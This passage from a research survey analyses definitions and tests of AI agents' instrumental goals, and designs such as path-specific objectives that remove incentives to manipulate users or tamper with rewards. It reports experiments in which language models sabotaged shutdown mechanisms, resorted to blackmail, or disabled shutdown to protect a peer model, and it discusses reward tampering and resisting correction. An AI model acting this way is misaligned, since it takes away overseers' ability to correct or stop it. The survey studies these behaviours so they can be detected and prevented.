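The driver starts without a permit and takes road A. He would earn 5 there even if he received no permit, so the permit has no ICI. But if he were guaranteed the permit, he would earn more by taking road B, which would pay 6 instead of nothing. The permit therefore passes Ward and colleagues' test, and by their definition he intentionally obtains it, although it is of no use to him on road A.

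Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same consequence. Its first stage uses the same inequality, and its second requires that no better value was possible. On road A the driver always gets the permit, so no other value is possible and the permit passes.

A guarantee can remove an agent's reason for acting by providing what the action was meant to achieve, as the guaranteed insurance payment does for Bob. It can also do so by making a different action more attractive, which is all the permit does. The driver rejects road B because he lacks a permit, but getting one is not part of why road A is worth taking. Ward and colleagues' definition counts both kinds of outcome because it evaluates the permit on the road the driver did not take, whereas the ICI evaluates it on the road he took.

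In Pearl's terms, the ICI test measures a natural indirect effect, the effect that switching roads has on utility through the permit. The intention test measures the corresponding natural direct effect, the effect that switching roads would have on utility if the permit stayed as it was. The two are linked when the decision and the outcome contribute additively to utility. In that case, if guaranteeing an outcome makes an otherwise worse alternative as good as the agent's choice, the outcome itself must add to utility, so losing it would lower utility under the agent's actual decision too. The link fails here because the permit's value depends on the road.

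*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test from a discussion of legal intent that gives a more natural answer here. An agent intends the effects whose absence would make its action a failure, as the agent sees things when it acts. The driver has not failed if there is no permit on road A, and Bob has not failed if the car survives, but the sales system has failed if the customer does not believe the lie. However, the test can miss effects that an agent intends. Alice gave to charity at a cost of 5 for three benefits worth 4 each. If one benefit failed to arrive, she would still come out 3 ahead, so her donation would not be a failure, yet she gave for the sake of all three.

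The three cases come out as follows:

| Outcome | ICI? | Intentionally caused? | Would its absence be a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a car that Bob would rather spare | Yes | No | No |
| The customer's false belief | No | Yes, compared with silence; no, compared with honesty | Yes |
| The permit on road A | No | Yes | No |

The customer's false belief is the most worrying of the three for safety, because the system deceives her to make the sale. The ICI does not capture this deception because honest persuasion would also have made the sale.

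### Actions that depend on what would have happened

In *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, Compagno and Zennaro (2026) propose an account with no decision or utility variables. They argue that a causal model describes a system left to itself, while an agent acts on the system from outside. In their main example, the weather and a heater both affect a room's temperature but not each other. If someone turns on the heater whenever the room would otherwise be cold, the records will show a correlation between the weather and the heater that the causal model cannot explain.

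They find fault with three existing ways of representing that person:

- A modeller can adjust the outside factor behind the heater so that the heater is on as often as the weather is bad. This reproduces the frequency but represents neither the person's awareness of the room nor any goal.
- A modeller can add a variable for the intention, which depends on the temperature and controls the heater. The heater affects the temperature, so the arrows form a loop. Compagno and Zennaro put Ward and colleagues' decision and utility variables in the same group. They add that such models reduce the agent to one more mechanism and blur the line between what the agent does and what the system does on its own.
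- A modeller can spread the story over time, with the earlier temperature affecting the later heater. This avoids the loop but requires observations at several times.

The objection about loops does not apply to structural causal influence models (SCIMs), which exclude loops by definition. The diagram has no arrow from the insurance payment to Bob's decision. The payment matters because he compares policies by their expected results, a comparison made outside the diagram. The objection about mechanisms is stronger. A SCIM separates the agent from its environment by leaving the decision's rule open, but it has no rule for what would happen to the heater if nobody touched it.

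Compagno and Zennaro supply that missing baseline. They make two copies of the causal model with the same outside factors. The first represents what would have happened without the agent, and the second represents what did happen. In the second copy, they replace the heater's equation with a rule that depends on the temperature in the first. They call this an intentional intervention. The action thus depends on how warm the room would have been without it, which is a counterfactual version of the action's own effect. Arrows run only from the first copy to the second, so there is no loop.

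The construction assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure and acts much faster than the outside factors change. If the weather changed while the person was walking to the heater, the two copies could no longer share the same weather.

Compagno and Zennaro find out what an agent is aiming at by intervening on each effect of its action and checking whether the action changes. Their example is a smoker, whose smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. In their simulation, the smoker's rule is to smoke if pleasure in the copy without the agent is above 1. By their equations, he smokes about 60% of the time. Setting lung damage to zero doesn't change this rate, but setting pleasure to zero stops him smoking. They conclude that he smokes for the pleasure and not for the damage.

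The method identifies the variable that the action depends on, but not the value the agent wants it to have. The person at the heater acts when warmth is missing and would stop if warmth were guaranteed. But if the simulated smoker's pleasure were fixed at 2, his rule would make him smoke all the time, even though he would no longer have a reason to smoke for pleasure.

Compagno and Zennaro allow any rule, including irrational ones, because people often act irrationally. In their heater simulation, the agent's rule strays far from its supposed goal of a warm room. Without the agent, the heater is on half the time. The agent turns it on if the room would otherwise be cold and off if it would be warm. So in a quarter of cases, when the day is cold and the heater would have come on by itself, the agent switches it off and the room stays cold. One can still detect the agent from the results,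 because the heater now depends on the weather, but it would be hard to infer that the agent wants a warm room.

We can also apply their test to the three cases above if we assume that each agent knows about the intervention and changes its choice only when it would gain by doing so.

- Bob burns the garage whether the car is fixed as safe or as destroyed, so the car is not his aim.
- If nothing could give the customer a false belief, the sales system would turn to honest persuasion. The false belief is therefore an aim, and no reference set is needed to show it.
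- If the driver is given the permit, he switches to road B, so the permit counts as an aim.

These verdicts match those of Ward and colleagues' definition, including the doubtful one about the permit. Compagno and Zennaro prove that their method works for simple forks, in which an action has separate effects, and leave more general methods to future work. Their proof does not cover the permit case, because the driver's pay depends on both the road and the permit. Dropping decision and utility variables does not by itself solve the problem, since the test still depends on whether the agent would act differently, not on whether the outcome was useful to it.

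### When the agent's causal model is wrong

The assumption that the agent knows the true causal structure excludes people like Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. It also excludes a man who smokes because he believes it protects his lungs. If an experimenter secretly made his cigarettes harmless, he would go on smoking, and the test would wrongly indicate that protecting his lungs was not a reason he smoked. He would stop if he learned that the cigarettes now had no effect on his lungs.

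For more complex or disputed systems, Compagno and Zennaro accept that the assumption would have to be replaced by a description of the agent's epistemic state, citing Halpern and Friedenberg (2025), in *Intents in Actions*. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition, an epistemic state is a probability distribution over causal models together with a utility function. Ashton explains it as a distribution over all the ways the world might be. The smoker's epistemic state would give a high probability to a model in which smoking prevents lung damage. If healthy lungs were guaranteed, not smoking would be at least as good as smoking, averaged over the models he considers possible, so the definition would identify his intention even though his beliefs are false.

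A SCIM interpreted as the agent's own model of the world can represent the same false belief. It can also represent some doubt about the equations by including an outside factor that determines which equation holds. But it has a single diagram without loops, so it cannot directly represent someone who is unsure whether stress makes him smoke or smoking makes him stressed. A distribution over causal models can give some probability to each direction.

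## Testing for instrumental goals from behaviour

An auditor who wants to apply Ward and colleagues' definition needs the agent's utility function and its model of the world, and for most AI systems nobody can write down either. The auditor could instead test whether the agent still acts when it knows the outcome is guaranteed. For example, to find out why Bob burns garages, someone could arrange for the insurer to pay him anyway, tell him so, and see whether he still sets the fire.

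Ward and colleagues turn this idea into a behavioural definition. They represent the agent as a *policy oracle* Γ, a function that takes any intervention on the environment and returns the policy the agent would follow after it. The model M of the environment needs no utility variable. Let π = Γ(M) be the agent's policy when nobody intervenes. The agent *behaviourally intends* to cause an outcome of O in setting e if there is a set of variables **Y** that includes O, with chosen settings that include e, such that

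$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}})$$

The behavioural test uses the same contextual intervention and smallest-set rules as the earlier definition. The only difference is that the observer checks whether the policy changes, instead of comparing expected utilities.

Bob's oracle returns "burn" when nobody intervenes. It returns "leave" if an intervention sets either the payment or the fire to the value it would have had if Bob had chosen to burn. It still returns "burn" if only the car is set this way. The observer reaches the same verdicts as before without knowing how much Bob values the payout.

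### When behaviour reveals reasons

Ward and colleagues' Theorem 14 states that behavioural intention and the original, subjective definition agree under two assumptions:

- The agent is *robustly optimal*, which means that it maximises expected utility under every intervention and not only in its usual environment.
- The agent chooses a policy over an alternative only if the policy gives it strictly higher utility.

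The proof relies on the fact that a guarantee leaves the value of the agent's own policy unchanged, because it only gives variables the values they would have had under that policy. If the agent switches to another policy once the outcome is guaranteed, the new policy must now be worth at least as much as the old one, because the agent is optimal. This is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. If the alternative is now strictly better, an optimal agent switches to it. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could keep its old policy, so the proof needs the second assumption to show that it switches.

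Such a tie would arise if arson had no downside for Bob. Burning the garage would be worth 7.2 to him, and leaving it alone would be worth the same if he were going to get the payment anyway. By the subjective definition, he intends the payment. But if he stuck to his usual plan whenever two options were equally good, he would still burn the garage, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he did not do it for the money.

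Read literally, the second assumption excludes every agent with two equally good optimal policies, since neither is strictly better. The published proof uses a weaker reading, in which the alternative is a baseline that the agent departs from only if it gains something by doing so. For Bob, the natural baseline is leaving the garage alone.

Without robust optimality, the test can give both false negatives and false positives. An agent that acts from habit may keep behaving the same way after its reason for doing so is gone, so the test misses its intention. A system may also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to any goal, and the definition still ascribes an intention to it. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as utility maximisers.

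### CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to agents that play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on this version and then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent still went to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer went to the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did intend to get the coin.

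The test covered the coin alone, because checking every set of outcomes that includes the coin is infeasible. It therefore shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent to go to the end. The intervention also only made the coin easy to get, which is weaker than guaranteeing it by crediting the agent with the coin wherever it went.

The other demonstrations used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Ward and colleagues treated a prompt as the environment and an added sentence as the intervention, and counted any change in the meaning of the reply as a change of policy.

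In one dialogue, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help.

In another experiment, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but carried on if the user had suggested an apple. So GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

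A variant tested for an instrumental goal. GPT-4 still had to make the user say "banana", but the prompt now stated that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. After the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana".

The monkey dialogue is weaker evidence than the banana dialogue. GPT-4 had completed the step itself by giving the hint that led the user to say "monkey", and any system working through a list of steps would then move on to the next one. The test would match the definition more closely if the user mentioned a monkey before GPT-4 had done anything. Ward and colleagues also show only one dialogue for each condition, although a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

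### When the intervention changes more than the outcome

Ward and colleagues include a case in which the test gives a doubtful result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text containing instructions for making something dangerous into English, and it did. When the user repeated the request but named the dangerous thing and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was fixed, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to give the user that knowledge.

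Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for the refusal:

- GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named it. It would then resemble Louis, who did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and it did not intend to pass on dangerous knowledge.
- GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, but the explicit mention led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to give the user the knowledge when it translated the text.

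The added sentence changed the model's beliefs under the first explanation and its goals under the second. The definition allows neither, because the intervention is supposed to change only the outcome. This difficulty is hard to avoid because a policy oracle takes the intervention as its input, so an agent has to know about a guarantee before it can respond to it. For a language model, that usually means putting the guarantee in the prompt, where it can also reveal what the task is about or how the user sees it. Even the message about the ambulance may have done more than guarantee medical help, since it could suggest that a professional had already assessed the patient.

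An auditor could use two control prompts. The first would name the dangerous thing without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If the model refuses that request too, the name explains the refusal. In the second, the user would claim to know everything in the text without naming its subject. If the model then translates as before, there is no sign that it was trying to inform the user. To decide between the two explanations, the auditor could ask the model in a separate conversation what the French text describes.

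### What behaviour reveals about an agent's model

Theorem 14 assumes that the agent has the same causal model as the observer. Ward and colleagues support this assumption by citing *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing, shifting or reversing it. Richens and Everitt also allow random mixtures of these. If an agent chooses optimally under all of them, then in almost all environments its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that affect its utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the model recovered from its choices has errors proportional to the shortfall and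 may lack weak causal links.

The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the agent switches decisions. In a made-up example, a doctor gains 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. An observer tells her that a randomly chosen share of patients has been cured, and raises that share until she stops treating. If she stops at 37.5%, a patient must then be equally likely to be sick or healthy, so 0.625 × p = 0.5, where p is the original probability of illness. The observer can therefore infer from her decisions that p is 0.8, without examining any patients.

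This result supports Ward and colleagues only indirectly, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through anything in the environment. A system that labels images meets this condition, because its label does not change the picture. But an instrumental goal requires a path from the decision through some other variable to utility. The assumption rules out every such path, so the proof covers only tasks in which the agent has no instrumental goals. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to other tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this in the 2024 paper.

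The theorem also recovers probabilities under interventions, but not what would have happened in each particular setting. Ward and colleagues' definition requires both, for example to exclude the submarines that reached the spy's minefield by luck.

A later theorem does cover agents that act on their environment over many steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals. They assume that:

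- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the effects of its actions have fixed probabilities;
- the agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random;
- its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

From the policy of such an agent, an algorithm can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

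$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The algorithm offers the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot both achieve. The agent's action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices narrow down P. If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for sequences of 51 sub-goals, the estimate of P is off by at most 0.1. If the agent succeeds half as often as an optimal one, this bound rises to about 0.14. An agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its next action need not have learned anything about these probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing a single policy that is optimal for such goals whatever the probabilities are.

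They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the last assumption. The average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to partially observed environments.

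Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers what the agent knows about how its actions change the world, but not the causal direction between variables that change at the same moment. It also recovers the environment's true dynamics without showing that the agent uses them to plan. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm returns the agent's own model, on which its intentions depend, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model, but this assumes that the agent has such a model. Behaviour in familiar settings is also a limited guide to behaviour elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on how an agent guided by a world model could act in settings not yet observed.

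### Do language models use the means they have?

The behavioural test works best on an agent that does everything it can to achieve its goal. Early attempts to measure goal-directedness, including *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024), tended to equate it with task performance. This makes it hard to distinguish an agent that doesn't try from one that tries but lacks the ability.

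Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with the result it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model could reach 17 cm given how well it can measure, and that it actually builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it a task that involved only measuring, and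 then simulated the towers it would have built with measurements of that quality.

The experiments covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. The other tasks were to build two towers of nearly equal height. In the hardest version, the models had to measure the blocks as well as build with them, and the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones or inserted irrelevant text.

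Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but the model still fell well short of what it could do.

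Measuring the blocks is a means to a good tower, and these models neglected it even though they were able to do it. They were not optimal even relative to their own abilities, so the first assumption of Theorem 14 did not hold for them. If a guarantee leaves such a model's behaviour unchanged, the outcome may still have been its aim, because the model may have failed to adapt even though it could. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be serving another goal acquired in training, such as finishing quickly. All eight models are now several generations old.

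*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes, which try to read goal-relevant information from a model's internal activations. The researchers changed the agent's environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent was robust to changes that did not alter the difficulty, and it handled instrumental goals, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected it. An auditor who puts a guarantee in a prompt may be adding such a cue.

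### A benchmark without an intervention

Other researchers look for instrumental goals in what models write. InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, consists of 76 scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour and self-replication. A second language model scores each answer for signs of the behaviour that the scenario tests for. The instrumental rate is the share of answers that score at least 0.5 out of 1.

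Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common, as one might expect from arguments about instrumental convergence. They tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from successive points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally to earn rewards for answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. GPT-4o scored the benchmark answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored them again as a check.

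| Stage of training | Instrumental rate | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

The rate rose early and later fell below its starting point. Between the first version and the last, 13 scenarios changed from positive to negative and 3 changed from negative to positive. Alparslan and colleagues report slightly different significance levels in the abstract and body of their paper, but all are below 0.05. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

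The decline is better supported than the peak. At step 200, GPT-4o scored 46% of the answers as positive. If Gemini had scored them without regard to their content, the two judges would still have agreed on between 46% and 54% of them, depending on how often Gemini gave a positive score. Their actual agreement was 55%, which is barely higher. But the decline could be an effect of the length limit of 1,024 that Alparslan and colleagues set for each response. If the later versions reasoned for longer, the judges may have seen less of their final answers.

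The larger problem is that the benchmark includes no intervention. In one scenario, the model must run a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and describe any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes covert steps may have the goal of making the conference succeed, or it may just be answering the question. Alparslan and colleagues found that the tone of the prompts accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. They also note that a positive score does not show that the model has a corresponding goal. Pairing each scenario with an altered version would give stronger evidence. In the conference scenario, the altered version could state that the sceptics have agreed not to disrupt the event. If the model then stops describing covert steps, their purpose was probably to prevent disruption.

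### Shutdown resistance and ambiguous instructions

The best-known experiments on instrumental goals test whether language models prevent their own shutdown. In a set-up introduced by Palisade Research, a model works on a simple task and may be told that its machine will be shut down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey when this instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most general instructions.

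The interpretability team at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the prompt stated that complying with shutdown took priority, the model no longer resisted shutdown.

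Palisade had also tried clearer instructions. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes a series of prompts, the strictest of which told the model that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common but did not end. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance even rose from 93% to 97% under stricter prompting, and Palisade's researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions could not fully explain the resistance.

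The two sides disagree partly because a clearer instruction does not test what they want to know. It changes how much obedience matters to the model, whereas a guarantee would change whether the model needs to stay on to finish its task. As an invented example, suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to a model and that allowing the shutdown, as instructed, is worth 5. A second model has the same values but also values staying on for its own sake at 3. Each cell gives the utility of resisting, then of complying.

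| Change to the prompt | Values only the task and obedience | Also values staying on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 or 5: resists | 13 or 5: resists |
| Obedience matters more (worth 20) | 10 or 20: complies | 13 or 20: complies |
| The task matters less (worth 4) | 4 or 5: complies | 7 or 5: resists |
| Another system will finish the task | 10 or 15: complies | 13 or 15: complies |
| Another system will finish the task, and there is no instruction to allow shutdown | 10 or 10: complies if it resists only for a strict gain | 13 or 10: resists |

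Both models comply when the prompt gives priority to shutdown, so DeepMind's result is consistent with either. It shows only that any value Gemini places on staying on is too small to outweigh a clear order. It also doesn't rule out that staying on was an instrumental goal under the original prompt. If Gemini resisted to complete its main goal, as DeepMind concluded, then staying on was a means to that goal, just as it is for the coffee robot. The ambiguity explains why Gemini gave the task more weight than the instruction to allow shutdown.

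The guarantee in the fourth row would show whether the model resists for the sake of the task. To test whether it also values staying on for its own sake, an experimenter has to remove the other reasons for resisting, along with any instruction to allow shutdown that could outweigh this preference. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that in simple scenarios, models always complied with shutdown if the prompt contained no conflicting goals. This result is evidence against a strong preference for staying on, but a weak preference would not show if the prompt still told the model to allow shutdown. The article also describes earlier experiments by Anthropic in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only threat was replacement by another model. That setup is closer to the last row, provided the replacement would have pursued the same goal.

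No change in the table makes either model more likely to resist, so the table does not explain the increase for Grok 4. The increase may be due to chance, or the stricter wording may have had some effect besides making obedience more important, as the added sentence did in the translation case. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication of DeepMind's test, proposes raising the stakes of the task while keeping the clear instruction, to see whether resistance returns. For it to return under the table's values, finishing the task would have to be worth more than 20.

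Another Google DeepMind team has tried the change in the third row. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when the team removed language that stressed the importance of the goal. This result is better evidence against an independent preference for staying on than the result of the clearer instruction, because the second model in the table would have kept resisting after this change.

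The same article describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected other models from shutdown. Their prompts did not stress the importance of the task either, yet Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good interactions with the other model. The missing emphasis makes it less likely that the model was protecting its peer just to complete an assigned task, but it does not show what the model was trying to achieve. To test that, the experimenters could guarantee to the model that a copy of its peer will keep running elsewhere whatever happens to this one. If the model then leaves the mechanism alone, but still disables it after a control message of similar length and tone, it was probably acting to keep its peer running.

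## Designs that remove the incentive to use a variable

A behavioural test can detect an instrumental goal only once a system has it. Designers can also try to choose an objective that gives the system no reason to acquire the goal. The instrumental control incentive (ICI) and intention share a graphical criterion. If no directed path runs from the decision through a variable X to utility, then X has no ICI and the agent intends no outcome of X, whatever the policy and the equations.

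Removing a path means deleting at least one of its arrows, and designers do not control most arrows. Designers cannot stop posts from changing people's opinions, or opinions from affecting clicks. But they choose what counts as utility, so they can replace clicks with a score that does not depend on the user's new opinions.

Designers could instead keep the path and reward the recommender for giving users the right opinions, but somebody would then have to decide which opinions are right. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs may be delicate in this sense. The market price of an asset, which the law may forbid an agent to steer, may also be delicate, as may the code that calculates an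 agent's reward, which the agent could alter to escape a penalty. In such cases, Farquhar and colleagues prefer an agent with no incentive to control the variable to one with an incentive to give it the "right" value.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

In the recommender diagram from *Agent Incentives*, one arrow runs from the posts to the user's later opinions and another from those opinions to clicks. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for actual clicks. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the new utility, so the recommender has no ICI on them. It still has an ICI on predicted clicks, which gives it a reason to choose posts that suit the user.

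Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict whether the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. In the invented click table from the discussion of ICIs, a neutral post gets 5 clicks and a polarising post gets 8, but the polarising post would get only 4 if it didn't shift the user's opinion. Including that shift therefore changes which post is predicted to get more clicks.

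| Basis for the score | Neutral post | Polarising post | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 5 | 8 | Polarising |
| Clicks predicted for the original opinion | 5 | 4 | Neutral |
| Clicks predicted from past records | 5 | 8 | Polarising |

If the model simply learns from past records, the recommender's score does not depend on the user's later opinion, so the recommender has no ICI on that opinion and does not intend to shift it. Users are no better off, however, because the recommender still shows the polarising post when the model attributes clicks that came from shifted opinions to that post.

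Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. This could work if opinions shift gradually over a long series of posts, but it would fail in the case shown in the table, where a single polarising post is enough to shift them.

A frozen model of the user also goes out of date. Someone who takes up gardening will keep getting posts chosen for her old interests. The designers could retrain the model on her recent clicks, but earlier posts may have shaped the opinions behind those clicks, and retraining would then reopen the causal path through her opinions.

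### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of the decision that travel along chosen causal paths. To leave out the effects that pass through delicate variables Z, the designers choose a default action ā and score each possible action a by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

This is the expected utility of a if the delicate variables took the values they would have under the default action ā. Subtracting the expected utility of ā gives the natural direct effect of switching from ā to a, which excludes the indirect effect through Z on which an ICI depends.

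In the click table, if the neutral post is the default, the calculation leaves the user's opinion unchanged. The neutral post then scores 5 and the polarising post 4, so the agent picks the neutral one. If the polarising post is the default, the calculation uses the shifted opinion. The neutral post then scores 7 and the polarising post 8, so the agent picks the polarising one. Opinion has no ICI in either case, so the default alone determines which post the user sees. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy the designers trust.

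For tasks with many steps, they divide the state of the environment into a delicate part and a robust part. Normally, the agent's action and the robust part can both affect the delicate part at the next step. The objective cuts both of these arrows at the current step and all later ones. Training then works as follows:

1. The designers decide which variables are delicate and choose a default.
2. They predict how the delicate variables would develop under the default.
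3. They calculate the agent's reward as if those predictions were true.
4. A standard learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise the calculated reward.

For the second step, designers can predict the variables by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variables usually change, or assuming that they stay the same. The prediction must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because that dependence would restore the path.

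Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simple task in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the method calculates the reward as if the person were still in the way. The agent then gains nothing by pushing the person, so it takes the long way.

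A second version of the agent acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. When this happened, it took the short way, since the calculation now started from a clear path. A path-specific objective therefore lets an agent take advantage of a change in a delicate variable but gives it no reason to cause that change. Farquhar and colleagues also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for pushing the person, a penalty that was not used in training. The ordinary agent scored −1, the version with random actions 0.9, and the version without them 1.

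Another experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who got good recommendations returned more often. A population of neural networks learned to predict users' interests, and copies of the best networks regularly replaced the worst. This selection favoured networks that had made their users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recalculated the selection score as if users' preferences had developed under the default.

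Over 100 runs, preferences changed less than with the ordinary score, and the networks were about as accurate. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time. All three ways of predicting the default had similar effects. Preferences still drifted, however, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

### Preventing reward tampering

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions according to a reward function, but the agent may be able to interfere with this process. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish between tampering with the reward function itself, for example by rewriting it, and tampering with its inputs, for example by blocking a camera that supplies information to it. Each kind of tampering has its own design principles, which together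 can prevent both kinds from being instrumental goals.

In the first kind, the path runs from the agent's action through the reward function to its later rewards. One remedy, current-RF optimisation, evaluates future states with a frozen copy of the current reward function. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each day it cleans, but could rewrite its reward function to get 100 for each day it stands still. If its objective is the reward it will receive, it does better by rewriting the function. If its future states are evaluated with the frozen copy, standing still earns 0, so it gains nothing by rewriting its reward function.

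Farquhar and colleagues interpret this remedy as a path-specific objective. The reward function is the delicate variable, and the default is for it to stay as it is. They interpret two other proposals in the same way:

- A counterfactual reward function rewards the agent according to the function that would have existed under a default policy.
- Decoupled approval, from Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent took. An action that corrupts the feedback therefore does not raise its own score.

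Farquhar and colleagues point out that work on reward tampering often assumes that the reward function cannot directly influence the rest of the environment. A related problem can arise if the function influences the agent's own later behaviour. Suppose the designers plan to change the cleaning robot's reward function tomorrow to reward watering plants instead, and the robot will then follow the new function. The frozen copy assigns 1 to a day of cleaning and 0 to a day of watering, so this remedy for tampering gives the robot a reason to resist correction.

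The path now runs from the robot's action through the reward function to the robot's later behaviour, and then to the frozen score. A full path-specific objective also cuts this path by keeping the reward function at its default value throughout the calculation, including where the function determines what the robot does tomorrow. Preventing the change then has no effect on the robot's score.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

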